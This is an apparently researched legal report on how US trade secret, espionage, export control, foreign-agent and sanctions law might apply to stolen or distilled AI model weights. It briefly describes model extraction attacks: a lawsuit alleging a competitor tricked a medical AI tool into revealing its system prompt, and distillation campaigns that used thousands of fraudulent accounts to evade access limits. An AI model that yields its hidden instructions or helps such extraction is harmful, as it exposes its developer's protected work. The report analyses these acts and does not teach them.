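| Theft of trade secrets | Yes | 10 years | A thief who wants nobody to profit |
| Economic espionage | Yes | 15 years | Proving whom the thief meant or knew he would benefit |
| Computer fraud | No | Usually 5 years | Employees entitled to open the file |
| Wire fraud | No, but they must be confidential property | 20 years | Theft without deception |

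Wire fraud has the longest maximum sentence of the four charges, even though prosecutors don't have to prove any link to a foreign government. But judges sentence all four under the same guideline, which is based largely on financial loss, so the higher maximum matters little unless prosecutors can prove a large loss.

### An employee takes the weights to a start-up

Theft of trade secrets is the natural charge against an engineer who copies the weights of an unreleased model and brings them to a private start-up that has promised her shares. Her employer's records should show the copying, the shares are evidence that she wanted someone to profit, and she would struggle to claim that she expected no harm to her employer. The start-up's founders commit the same crime if they accept the weights knowing she stole them.

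The most likely dispute is about who knew what. The engineer may say that she had permission to test the model elsewhere, and the founders may say she told them she had trained it herself. Evidence on the start-up's computers could settle this if investigators can search them.

Economic espionage would require proof of a link to a foreign government, even if the start-up is in China, and prosecutors often do not bring that charge. *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, announced charges against three engineers accused of taking secrets from Google and other companies and transferring confidential data to places that included Iran. The charges were trade secret theft, attempt, conspiracy and obstruction of justice.

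An employee living in the United States is the easiest of these thieves to bring to court, provided the developer notices before she leaves.

### An intelligence service breaks in

If officers of a foreign intelligence service hack the developer and copy its weights, they commit economic espionage, and their intent is as easy to infer as Xu Yanjun's was. The hack is also computer fraud, and that charge would still apply if a court found that the developer had protected the weights too poorly for them to be a trade secret.

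The difficulty is proving who carried out the attack. Investigators may trace it to a group of hackers without being able to name the members. The evidence that identifies them may come from American spies or intercepted messages, and the government may drop a charge rather than reveal how it got that evidence.

Even if prosecutors could name the thief and had good evidence, there would probably be no trial, because American courts do not try defendants who have never appeared before them. In 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, including a count of economic espionage, and none of them has stood trial. In August 2026 prosecutors brought new charges against Iranians accused of stealing at least $3.4 billion in academic data and intellectual property through state-backed hacking, according to Law360's *Feds Bring New Charges Over $3.4B Iran-Backed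 Cybertheft*. With such charges the government can publicly name the people it blames and make it risky for them to travel, but it can't recover the stolen files.

### A criminal sells to an unknown buyer

Suppose a hacker steals the weights and sells them for cryptocurrency to a buyer whose name he never learns. A charge of trade secret theft fits well, because he wanted to profit and anyone who sells a developer's unreleased model knows that the sale will harm the developer. Computer fraud is an obvious additional charge.

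Economic espionage is difficult to prove, even if the buyer turns out to be a military laboratory, because the charge depends on what the seller intended or knew. A seller who refuses to ask about the buyer might still be convicted, since courts generally treat someone as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Peter Williams's broker openly advertised its Russian government customers, which would have been good evidence of knowledge. An anonymous account that pays unusually well is much weaker evidence, since a rich company could pay the same price.

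Whether anyone could arrest the hacker depends on where he lives and how carefully he handles the money. Selling exposes him to undercover agents. If an agent poses as a foreign official and the hacker agrees to a deal, prosecutors can charge attempted economic espionage even though no foreign government was involved.

A hacker who gives the weights away because he thinks AI should be free may have a defense to theft of trade secrets, but computer fraud law would still apply. Giving the weights away could do more harm than selling them, since every hostile government could download the file, but the maximum sentence would probably be lower.

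### Distillation copies abilities without the file

A developer that sells access to its model lets customers see the answers but not the weights. In distillation, someone uses the answers of a "teacher" model to train a "student," which learns some of the teacher's skills but has its own weights. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples for training a model made by Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents.

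Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model resembles reverse engineering, which means buying a product and studying it to learn how it works. American trade secret law normally allows reverse engineering. It protects owners against dishonest ways of obtaining a secret, but not against customers learning what they can from a product on sale. The civil statute has an exception for reverse engineering that the criminal sections lack, but the senators who managed the bill in 1996 wrote that someone who lawfully obtains a secret and can replicate it without breaking another law should be free to do so.

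Developers argue that distillers are not ordinary buyers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competing systems. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking such terms turns reverse engineering into misappropriation. She also describes a theory that the secret is everything the model has learned in training, which the owner has chosen not to release.

The most useful precedent for developers is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. Anyone could ask for a quote, but the Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many by machine could still be an improper way to acquire the database behind them. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation.

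It seems too optimistic to expect the insurance quotes case to protect developers against distillation. The quotes came from a secret database, and anyone who collected enough of them had copied a large part of it. A language model's answers are not stored pieces of its weights, so even 43 million of them would not give the distiller the weights file. To win, a developer would have to persuade a court that a model's abilities are themselves secret information, although it sells the use of those abilities to the public.

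A claim would be stronger if the distiller had extracted something the developer hid, such as a model's private reasoning or its system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before users talk to it). OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for allegedly tricking its model into revealing its system prompt. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the case ended early, so the court never decided whether this was theft. But Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, warn that if any user can obtain proprietary information by asking a model for it, a court may find that the information was too easy to discover to be a trade secret.

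False accounts make other charges more plausible. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company does not commit computer fraud merely by breaking a website's terms, but does if it keeps accessing the site after the owner has expressly revoked its permission. A laboratory that returns under false names after a developer has banned it would be in a similar position. Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of defendants who lied to win a contract, even though they had not intended to cause a net financial loss. Prosecutors would still have to show that the answers or the computing time were the developer's property, and prove who controlled the accounts.

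### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had bypassed its access restrictions to collect answers for training. Tishler reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. In an April 23 memo quoted by Asia Times, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" involving tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, the FBI and two other federal agencies publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies, according to *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot three weeks later, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese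 lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique, though they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. Elon Musk's earlier testimony in his suit against OpenAI gives their claim about distillation some support. He admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and he said that using other AIs to validate one's own is standard practice.

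The published figures came largely from companies that compete with those they accuse, so the figures are better evidence that mass querying took place than of how much it helped. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favors strong action against the Chinese laboratories, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory. A defendant could also claim that it used the answers only to check its own model, and Tishler notes that testing and training can look much the same to the company whose model is being queried.

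Economic espionage would be especially hard to charge. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in industry but do not instruct companies to distill American models. A company that follows such a policy may want to please the government, but Judge Chhabria doubted a similar theory in Ding's case.

No criminal charge over these campaigns was publicly known by mid-November, and no American developer was known to have sued the Chinese firms. The House committee on China recommended in April that such cases go to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The Center for Data Innovation thinks computer fraud law and civil trade secret law are probably not enough against state-affiliated extraction on this scale.

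Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a bill in April that would avoid the question of whether a model's abilities are a trade secret. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The definition also requires that the extractor evaded access controls, used false credentials or broke terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of queries, which would help them counter a company's claim that it was only testing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), but neither chamber had passed it at the time of that listing.

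As introduced, the bill relies on public lists and sanctions and does not make distillation a new crime. Its measures target foreign persons and entities, so they would not apply to xAI's distillation that Musk described.

Two other representatives introduced a more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to work with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026). One sponsor told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American developers and that distillation attacks reward stealing over innovation (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

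## Could the theft of a model be charged under existing national security law?

A thief who copies the weights of a commercial AI model and gives them to a hostile army has probably not violated the Espionage Act, the main American law against spying. Courts have applied the Act to information the government keeps secret, which does not usually include a private developer's weights. Export control law covers private technology, but the Commerce Department removed its only specific control on model weights in November 2026. Prosecutors can also charge people who secretly work for a foreign government, whatever they take, but that charge does not cover people who steal on their own initiative.

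### What the Espionage Act forbids

The Espionage Act's two main offenses are in sections 793 and 794 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Section 793 punishes a person who copies or obtains material connected with the national defense, or who passes it to someone not entitled to have it. It also covers a custodian who loses the material through gross negligence. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Section 794 punishes a person who delivers such information to a foreign government, or to any of its agents or citizens, with up to life in prison. A court can impose the death penalty in a few cases, for instance if the information directly concerned nuclear weapons or a major weapons system.

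To convict someone of copying or delivering, prosecutors must prove that she intended or had reason to believe that the information would be used to injure the United States or "to the advantage of any foreign nation". This may be easier to prove than the intent required for economic espionage. In Ding's case, Judge Chhabria distinguished helping the Chinese government, which was enough, from helping China as a country, which was not. An engineer who wants to advance her home country's AI industry arguably intends an advantage to a foreign nation, even if she has no government body in mind.

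The harder element to prove is that the weights are defense information. Part of section 793 applies to a person who holds defense information without authorization and fails to give it to the federal officer "entitled to receive it". No federal officer is normally entitled to a company's weights. This wording suggests that Congress was thinking mainly of the government's own secrets, although the offense of copying defense information does not include it.

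### Which information relates to the national defense?

The Espionage Act does not define national defense information, so courts have had to define it. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gorin v. United States* (1941). Gorin, a Soviet agent, paid a civilian who investigated for Naval Intelligence in California to disclose the contents of more than fifty reports. Most described the movements of Japanese officials and civilians on the West Coast. The two men argued that the Act protected only the places and things it listed, such as ships, forts and signal books. They said a broader reading would let a jury convict someone for sending a harmless report on crop yields abroad.

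The Court rejected the argument. It accepted the government's definition of national defense as "a generic concept of broad connotations" that covers the armed forces and "the related activities of national preparedness", and left juries to decide whether particular information fits. The justices thought the law's bad-faith requirement made it clear enough. They noted that if the military has published a report, someone who sends it abroad can hardly intend to give a foreign government an advantage.

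If *Gorin* were the only precedent, a prosecutor would have a reasonable case. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software can help an army break into enemy networks and protect its own, and a jury might well agree that the model's weights relate to preparedness for war.

An appeals court narrowed the definition four years later. Edmund Heine had collected information about the American aviation industry for a German company before the United States entered the war, using magazines, catalogs and letters to manufacturers. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote that the Act could not cover every activity that becomes "tributary to 'the national defense' in time of war", because in a modern war every activity does. He gave iron smelting, farmland and engineering schools as examples. The court reversed Heine's espionage conviction because the armed forces had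 made no effort to keep the information secret.

Hand's problem is acute for AI, since the same model can write advertisements and analyze satellite images. But Heine collected information that anyone willing to look could have found, whereas a developer guards its model's weights. *Heine* therefore does not decide whether the Act protects information that a company, rather than the government, keeps secret.

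Later courts have required that the information be "closely held", but have not always said by whom. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), a Navy analyst had given satellite photographs to a British magazine. The trial judge told the jury that information was closely held if it was not available to the public, a definition that unreleased weights would meet. In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), which concerned a Pentagon lawyer and her husband who had spied for East Germany, the appeals court wrote that secrecy depends on the government's actions. In *United States v. Rosen* (2006), a case about two lobbyists, the trial judge required prosecutors to prove that the government itself held the information closely.

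The narrower version is more convincing for private technology. All three cases involved government information, so the *Morison* judge had no reason to consider a company's secret. The broad version would also have odd results. A steelmaker's unpublished recipe for armor plate could be national defense information even if no official had heard of it, and the steelmaker's employees would have to guess whether a jury might later think so. A defendant could argue, with some force, that the Act was too vague to apply to her. No reported Espionage Act conviction appears to rest on technology that a company developed without government involvement.

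### The sailor who sold Navy manuals

Information can be closely held without being classified, as shown by the case of Jinchao Wei, a machinist's mate on the assault ship *Essex* in San Diego. In February 2022 a Chinese intelligence officer contacted Wei on social media, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state-owned shipbuilder. About a week later Wei told a friend in the Navy that the man wanted daily reports on which ships were in port, and that this was obviously espionage. The friend advised him to delete the contact, but the next day Wei moved the conversation to an encrypted app and started spying, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*.

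He sent the officer photographs, ship locations and about 60 technical and operating manuals covering systems such as steering, weapons control and aircraft elevators. He received a little over $12,000 in 18 months. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of six crimes, including espionage under section 794 and exporting military technical data without a license. In January 2026 a judge sentenced him to 200 months in prison.

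After his arrest, Wei told the FBI that he had shared "the unclassified document" and was not supposed to. The department describes export control warnings on the manuals' covers but mentions no classification markings. Wei was still convicted. The manuals described the workings of American warships, and he had taken them from restricted Navy computers, so the government could easily show that they concerned the national defense and that it kept them from the public.

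Prosecutors also had excellent evidence of Wei's state of mind. The Navy had recently trained him to recognize foreign recruiters. He used messages that disappeared after 72 hours, wrote receipts by hand so that his handler would pay him, and read a press release about another sailor's espionage conviction. Prosecutors had no comparable evidence against Ding, whose sentence was about one seventeenth as long. In Wei's case, they also did not need to show that the Navy had lost any money.

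Wei's prosecutors could show that the armed forces owned the manuals and controlled access to them. A prosecutor whose evidence came from a private developer's servers could not show this about a model's weights, even though the weights might be more secret than the manuals and far more useful to a foreign military.

### Who can classify a model?

Prosecutors could much more easily prove that the government closely held the weights if it had classified them. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009, only the president, the vice president, certain agency heads and officials to whom they have delegated the power can make the original decision to classify information. A developer's chief executive cannot classify a model, even one he thinks is dangerous.

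An official with this power must also find that:

- the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government;
- the information falls into a listed category, such as scientific or technological matters relating to national security;
- disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, in a way the official can identify or describe.

The weights of a powerful model might satisfy the second and third conditions, but they normally fail the first, because a developer that trains a model with its own money for its own customers has not produced it for the government. Testing by a federal agency does not change this. If government scientists find that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the agency may be able to classify their report, but the developer still owns the model.

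Under the order, a contractor that believes its work for an agency has produced information that needs classification must protect the information and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. This procedure would not help a developer that had built a model for itself rather than for an agency and wanted secrecy law to protect it.

### Models that the government builds or uses

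Whether existing national security law covers the theft of a model depends largely on the government's involvement with that model. Suppose an agency hires a company to train a model on classified intelligence reports. The government owns the reports and the model may reproduce parts of them, so the agency would almost certainly classify the weights. The Espionage Act would then apply to a thief even if she worked for the company. Christopher Boyce worked for TRW, a private contractor, when he sold secrets about spy satellites to the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison.

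A harder case is a commercial model that the developer has adapted for national security agencies, such as the Claude Gov models that Anthropic announced in June 2025. If an engineer copied the adapted weights from a classified network, prosecutors could cite the government's control of the network and the terms of the contract as evidence that the government held the weights closely. The commercial version on the developer's ordinary servers might have nearly the same weights, but staff without security clearances handle it every day. If she copied that version, a prosecutor could make a good argument that it relates to the national defense, because an enemy might study it to find weaknesses in the adapted version. That argument wouldn't show that the government held it closely, unless the contract also required the developer to guard the commercial version.

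Prosecutors have even less basis for a national security charge when an agency only pays for access to an ordinary commercial model. Similarly, the Army's purchase of trucks does not make every drawing in the manufacturer's office a defense secret.

Section 793 also protects places, including private laboratories that develop weapons or other "instruments for use in time of war" under a government contract. A developer's drone laboratory could qualify. But prosecutors would still have to prove that the thief was looking for national defense information, and she might have entered only to steal a chatbot's weights.

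### Nuclear information and *The Progressive*

Nuclear information is the main exception to the rule that an official has to classify a secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "restricted data" means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, about producing material such as plutonium, or about using that material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret", and the definition applies no matter who produced it. A person who discloses it intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life, and a person who only has reason to believe that the disclosure will do so faces up to ten years.

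In 1979, the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing information that a private person had worked out for himself. Howard Morland, a journalist without access to classified documents, had pieced together the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing his article, largely because wrongly allowing publication could help more countries build thermonuclear weapons. Before an appeals court could rule, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. As a result, no higher court decided whether the government could suppress information developed this way.

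An AI model could do what Morland did and combine published facts into a design that nobody had published. If its answer contained restricted data, the answer would be born secret. It is much less clear that the model's weights would be. Nearly all of the weights also serve other purposes, and a prosecutor would have to explain how they contain a weapon design. That case would be easy to make for a model that a weapons laboratory had trained on warhead simulations, and very weak for a general model that had learned some physics. The Act does not apply if the danger comes from a model's skill at hacking or biology.

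### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work. If publishing a patent application could harm national security, the head of the patent office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Several thousand of these orders are in force. Anyone who knows of an order and deliberately discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison.

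The Invention Secrecy Act is of almost no use against the theft of model weights. A secrecy order protects an invention described in a patent application, and a developer has little reason to put its weights in one, since a patent normally makes an invention public. An application might describe a new training method, but a thief who took the resulting model would not necessarily reveal that method, and she could be convicted only if she knew about the order.

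### Arms export rules

The Arms Export Control Act makes it a crime to send items on the U.S. Munitions List abroad without a license from the State Department. The list includes software and technical data as well as weapons, and it covers items that private companies own. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

Prosecutors can use the Arms Export Control Act against thieves. Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman, told hackers in China which files to steal from Boeing and other American companies, including data on the C-17 military transport plane. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to hack the companies and to export military data without a license, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. The same approach would work for the stolen weights of a model trained to guide a missile.

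An arms export charge would not work for most frontier models, because a general-purpose model is not a listed weapon. Just Security points out that frontier models can probably generate controlled technical information, such as plans for radar parts, for anyone with ordinary access. A prosecutor might argue that this ability makes the weights military technical data, but the same reasoning would require an arms license for an aerospace engineer who can draw radar parts. The stronger case would be against someone who used the model to produce the plans and sent them abroad.

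### The rule that listed model weights

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, covers technology with both civilian and military uses. A willful violation carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. The law fits model weights better than the Espionage Act does because it covers unclassified technology that belongs to private companies. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls on AI because they are the technology itself.

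On January 13, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security added "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" to its export controls. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* lists the bureau's reasons, including the risk that foreign adversaries would use the models to develop chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

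The new category, 4E091, covered the weights of a model whose developer had used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. The developer had to count later training, such as fine-tuning, toward the total. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes three exclusions:

- weights that someone had published;
- closed models less powerful than the best published model, measured by training operations;
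- closed models that a developer had built from published weights, if the additional training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher.

The second exclusion meant the threshold would rise over time. If someone published a model that had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, a closed model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer be covered by the rule. The bureau said it didn't believe any existing model met the criteria, but it expected some to soon.

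A developer needed a license to send controlled weights to any country, and officials would presumptively refuse one for all but a short list of allies. The bureau also claimed authority over some weights that developers produced abroad by training models on certain American-controlled chips. That authority would have helped against the hacker who copies an American developer's weights from a data center in Norway, a theft the trade secret laws may not cover.

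The rule's main advantage for prosecutors was that they would have had to prove only that someone willfully violated it by exporting a controlled file without a license. They would not have had to prove that the weights were a trade secret, that the developer had lost money or that a foreign government had benefited. The threshold was a crude measure of danger, though, since a small model trained for biological research could be dangerous and still fall below it.

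### How the control ended

The government never really enforced the AI diffusion rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The rule's text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months, although many accounts treat the rule as having ended that day. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* noted in July 2026 that the "rescission" consisted of a press release and an instruction not to enforce. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had concluded in May that this announcement was a rule that the administration should have submitted to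 Congress.

On November 19, 2026, the bureau issued a rule restricting the use of data centers by Chinese companies that rent computing power from abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same rule formally removed category 4E091. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule also ended the claim over weights trained abroad.

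Sending weights abroad between May 2025 and November 2026 would be harder to prosecute. The prohibition was still law, but the responsible department had publicly said it would not enforce it. A defendant could argue that she had no fair warning that the export was a crime, and prosecutors would have trouble proving that she broke the law willfully.

### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department controlled two models without using the list. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on June 12 the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. Officials call this an "is informed" letter, and it lets the department impose a license requirement on one company immediately,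 without publishing a rule or asking for comments. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Lawyers mainly argued about whether a person who types a question into a chatbot has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that they have, because the user sees only the answer, not the weights or code. The essay also calls it odd that the department cited a regulation about military intelligence in a small group of countries and then applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. But it accepts that giving someone access to the weights probably releases technology. A court could therefore reject most of the letter and still uphold its application to a stolen weights file.

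It is less clear whether such a letter binds a thief. The department addressed it to Anthropic, so a hacker could argue that nobody had informed him. An employee who knew about the letter and sent the weights abroad anyway would have a much weaker argument.

The restriction lasted less than three weeks. In a second letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos requirement. Anthropic then announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

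### What export law still covers

At the beginning of December 2026, no category on the Commerce Department's export control list specifically covered model weights. But an American company's unpublished weights normally still fall under the export regulations, which restrict even unlisted technology when it goes to certain recipients. A person needs a license to send the weights to an embargoed country such as North Korea, to most companies on the Entity List (the department's blacklist), or knowingly to a Chinese or Russian military intelligence body.

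The identity of the recipient matters almost as much as it does in an economic espionage case. An engineer who sends the weights to a Chinese military intelligence unit could face up to 20 years in prison for the export, and the sentencing guidelines may recommend a much longer sentence than for a theft without a provable loss. If she sends them to an ordinary private start-up in Shanghai, she may not need an export license. Giving them to an American competitor is not an export offense.

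Prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted willfully, which generally means knowing the export was unlawful. Someone who secretly copies a file knows she is breaking her employer's rules, but she may never have thought about export licenses. Wei's manuals had export warnings on their covers. A developer could put a similar warning in the folder holding its weights, though it would prove little if no license was required.

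The government can also control weights indirectly, by putting conditions on chip exports. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of some advanced chips to China case by case. According to National Law Review, it required cloud companies that received the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them. That condition governs what customers do with American hardware, so it would not apply to most thefts from an American developer.

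### Acting as an unregistered foreign agent

Section 951 of the criminal code requires anyone acting in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government to notify the attorney general first, unless they are a diplomat or another exception applies. Failing to do so carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The law can apply even if the information the person collects is not secret, valuable or connected with defense.

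Ji Chaoqun, a student in Chicago, worked for the same Chinese intelligence service as Xu Yanjun, the officer in the GE Aviation case. Ji bought background reports on eight people online and sent them to China. Anyone could have bought the reports, but a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered agent and other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison.

Section 951 is therefore the most dependable of these laws for prosecuting an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence officer to copy weights. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the weights are a trade secret or national defense information. They would need evidence of the relationship, such as instructions and payments, and the messages in Wei's case provided ample evidence of both.

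Under 18 U.S.C. § 951, it is a crime to act as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. In *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held that an agent must have agreed to act under the government's direction or control, and that independently pursuing the same goal is not enough. An engineer who steals weights and then looks for a government buyer was not yet an agent at the time of the theft. Ding's application to a talent program in Shanghai would have been weak evidence of such an agreement, since an applicant is asking for support and has not agreed to take orders. The law also covers only people who act in the United States, so it would not normally apply to an intelligence officer hacking from Beijing.

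### The charges compared

The last column assumes that a private developer trained the model with its own money and that the weights are unclassified.

| Statute | Protected information | Required mental state | Maximum prison term | Fit with private weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, § 793 | National defense information | For copying, intent or reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 10 years | Poor, unless the government holds the weights closely |
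| Espionage Act, § 794 | National defense information delivered to a foreign government, its agents or citizens | The same | Life; death in a few cases | Poor, for the same reason |
| Atomic Energy Act | Restricted data on nuclear weapons and materials | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation; reason to believe is enough for the lesser offense | Life; 10 years for the lesser offense | Poor, except for models trained on weapons data |
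| Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions under a secrecy order | Willful disclosure, knowing of the order | 2 years | Almost none |
| Arms Export Control Act | Items on the U.S. Munitions List, including software and technical data | Willfulness | 20 years | Good for purpose-built military models, poor for general ones |
| Export Control Reform Act | Listed dual-use technology, and unlisted technology for certain recipients | Willfulness | 20 years | Good if the recipient is restricted; otherwise weak since November 2026 |
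| Unregistered foreign agents, § 951 | None | Knowingly acting under a foreign government's direction or control | 10 years | Good for a recruited insider, none for a thief acting alone |

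## What do sanctions add to prosecution?

Sanctions let the American government punish foreign companies and people for trade secret theft without a trial, even if they never leave their own country. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up and a Chinese investor under a law that treats serious trade secret theft as a threat to the nation. Two months earlier Judge Chhabria had found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government, but the State Department did not need such evidence to impose sanctions.

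### Who can be listed

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 became law on January 5, 2023. It requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year and identify four kinds of foreign persons, which the U.S. Code lists:

- people and companies that "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft of Americans' trade secrets;
- people and companies that gave significant financial, material or technological support for such a theft, or provided goods or services to support it or benefit from it;
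- companies that a thief, beneficiary or supporter owns or controls, or that act on their behalf;
- chief executives and board members of a company that stole, benefited or gave support.

American citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. Ding is a permanent resident, so officials could sanction his company but not him.

The Act uses the same definition of a trade secret as the criminal law, so it would not help a developer that left its weights unprotected. But no part of the theft has to take place in the United States, so officials could sanction a hacker who copies weights from a data center in Norway.

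In the sanctions law, "knowingly" covers people who should have known as well as those who did. Suppose a laboratory in Beijing buys a powerful model very cheaply from a seller who cannot explain how he trained it. To convict the laboratory of receiving a stolen secret, prosecutors would have to prove that it knew about the theft or deliberately avoided finding out, but to sanction it, officials only have to conclude that a careful buyer would have realized the model was stolen. The law's grammar leaves it unclear whether "knowingly" even applies to a company that only benefited from a theft, and the clause on support does not mention knowledge.

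The theft must be significant, a term Congress did not define. It must also be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to the national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability of the United States. This test replaces the foreign beneficiary requirement for economic espionage. Under the Act, a thief who only wants to make money for a private company can still threaten national security if the stolen technology is important enough. The National Law Review notes that the test gives the government substantial discretion.

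### The menu of penalties

Once the president identifies a company, he must impose at least five of twelve penalties. He can freeze its property in the United States, block its banking transactions there, forbid Americans to invest significant amounts in it, or keep its executives out of the country. Other penalties, such as a ban on selling to the federal government or the loss of support from the Export-Import Bank, would not hurt a small foreign start-up. An administration could therefore obey the Act and barely affect the company. If the president identifies a foreign individual, he must freeze that person's assets and bar them from entering the country.

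The president can waive the penalties in the national interest if he explains his reasons to Congress within 15 days. Without a waiver, someone who willfully does forbidden business with a listed company faces up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for one count of stealing a trade secret. The Act expires on January 5, 2030, unless Congress extends it.

### The Russian broker

No administration used the Act in its first three years. On February 24, 2026, the State Department sanctioned Matrix LLC, the Russian broker doing business as Operation Zero that bought the hacking tools Peter Williams stole. It also sanctioned the broker's owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and Special Technology Services, an affiliated company in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

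The Treasury announced its own sanctions the same day under Executive Order 13694, which President Obama issued in 2015 to punish serious hacking. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* explains that the Treasury, like the State Department, listed Zelenyuk and Matrix. The Treasury also added several names, including Zelenyuk's assistant, a person suspected of links to the Trickbot cybercrime group, and another broker of hacking tools.

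The executive order requires a connection to hacking or similar activity, and a business that sold hacking tools easily met that requirement. The 2022 Act covers theft by any method, so the State Department could later use it against the company of a man who had copied documents into Apple Notes.

A court in Washington sentenced Williams on the day of the listings. Prosecutors could have him imprisoned because he was within their reach. Zelenyuk was not, so sanctions were the only penalty the government could realistically impose on the buyer.

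### Zhisuan and its investor

On October 19 the State Department used the Act again, against five Chinese entities. The Associated Press reported that the department said one of them, Zhisuan, had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft since January 5, 2023. The others were the start-up program MiraclePlus, two of its venture funds and a company that one of the funds owns, according to Freedom Bunker's *US Blacklists Sam Altman’s Old Y Combinator China Pick* (2026), a blog post that quotes the department's fact sheet.

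The department said that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake and gave Ding a platform to present his company. It treated this as significant support for the theft. Huxiu's *VC机构奇绩被美国制裁* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, puts the investment at 5.026 million yuan, or about $700,000.

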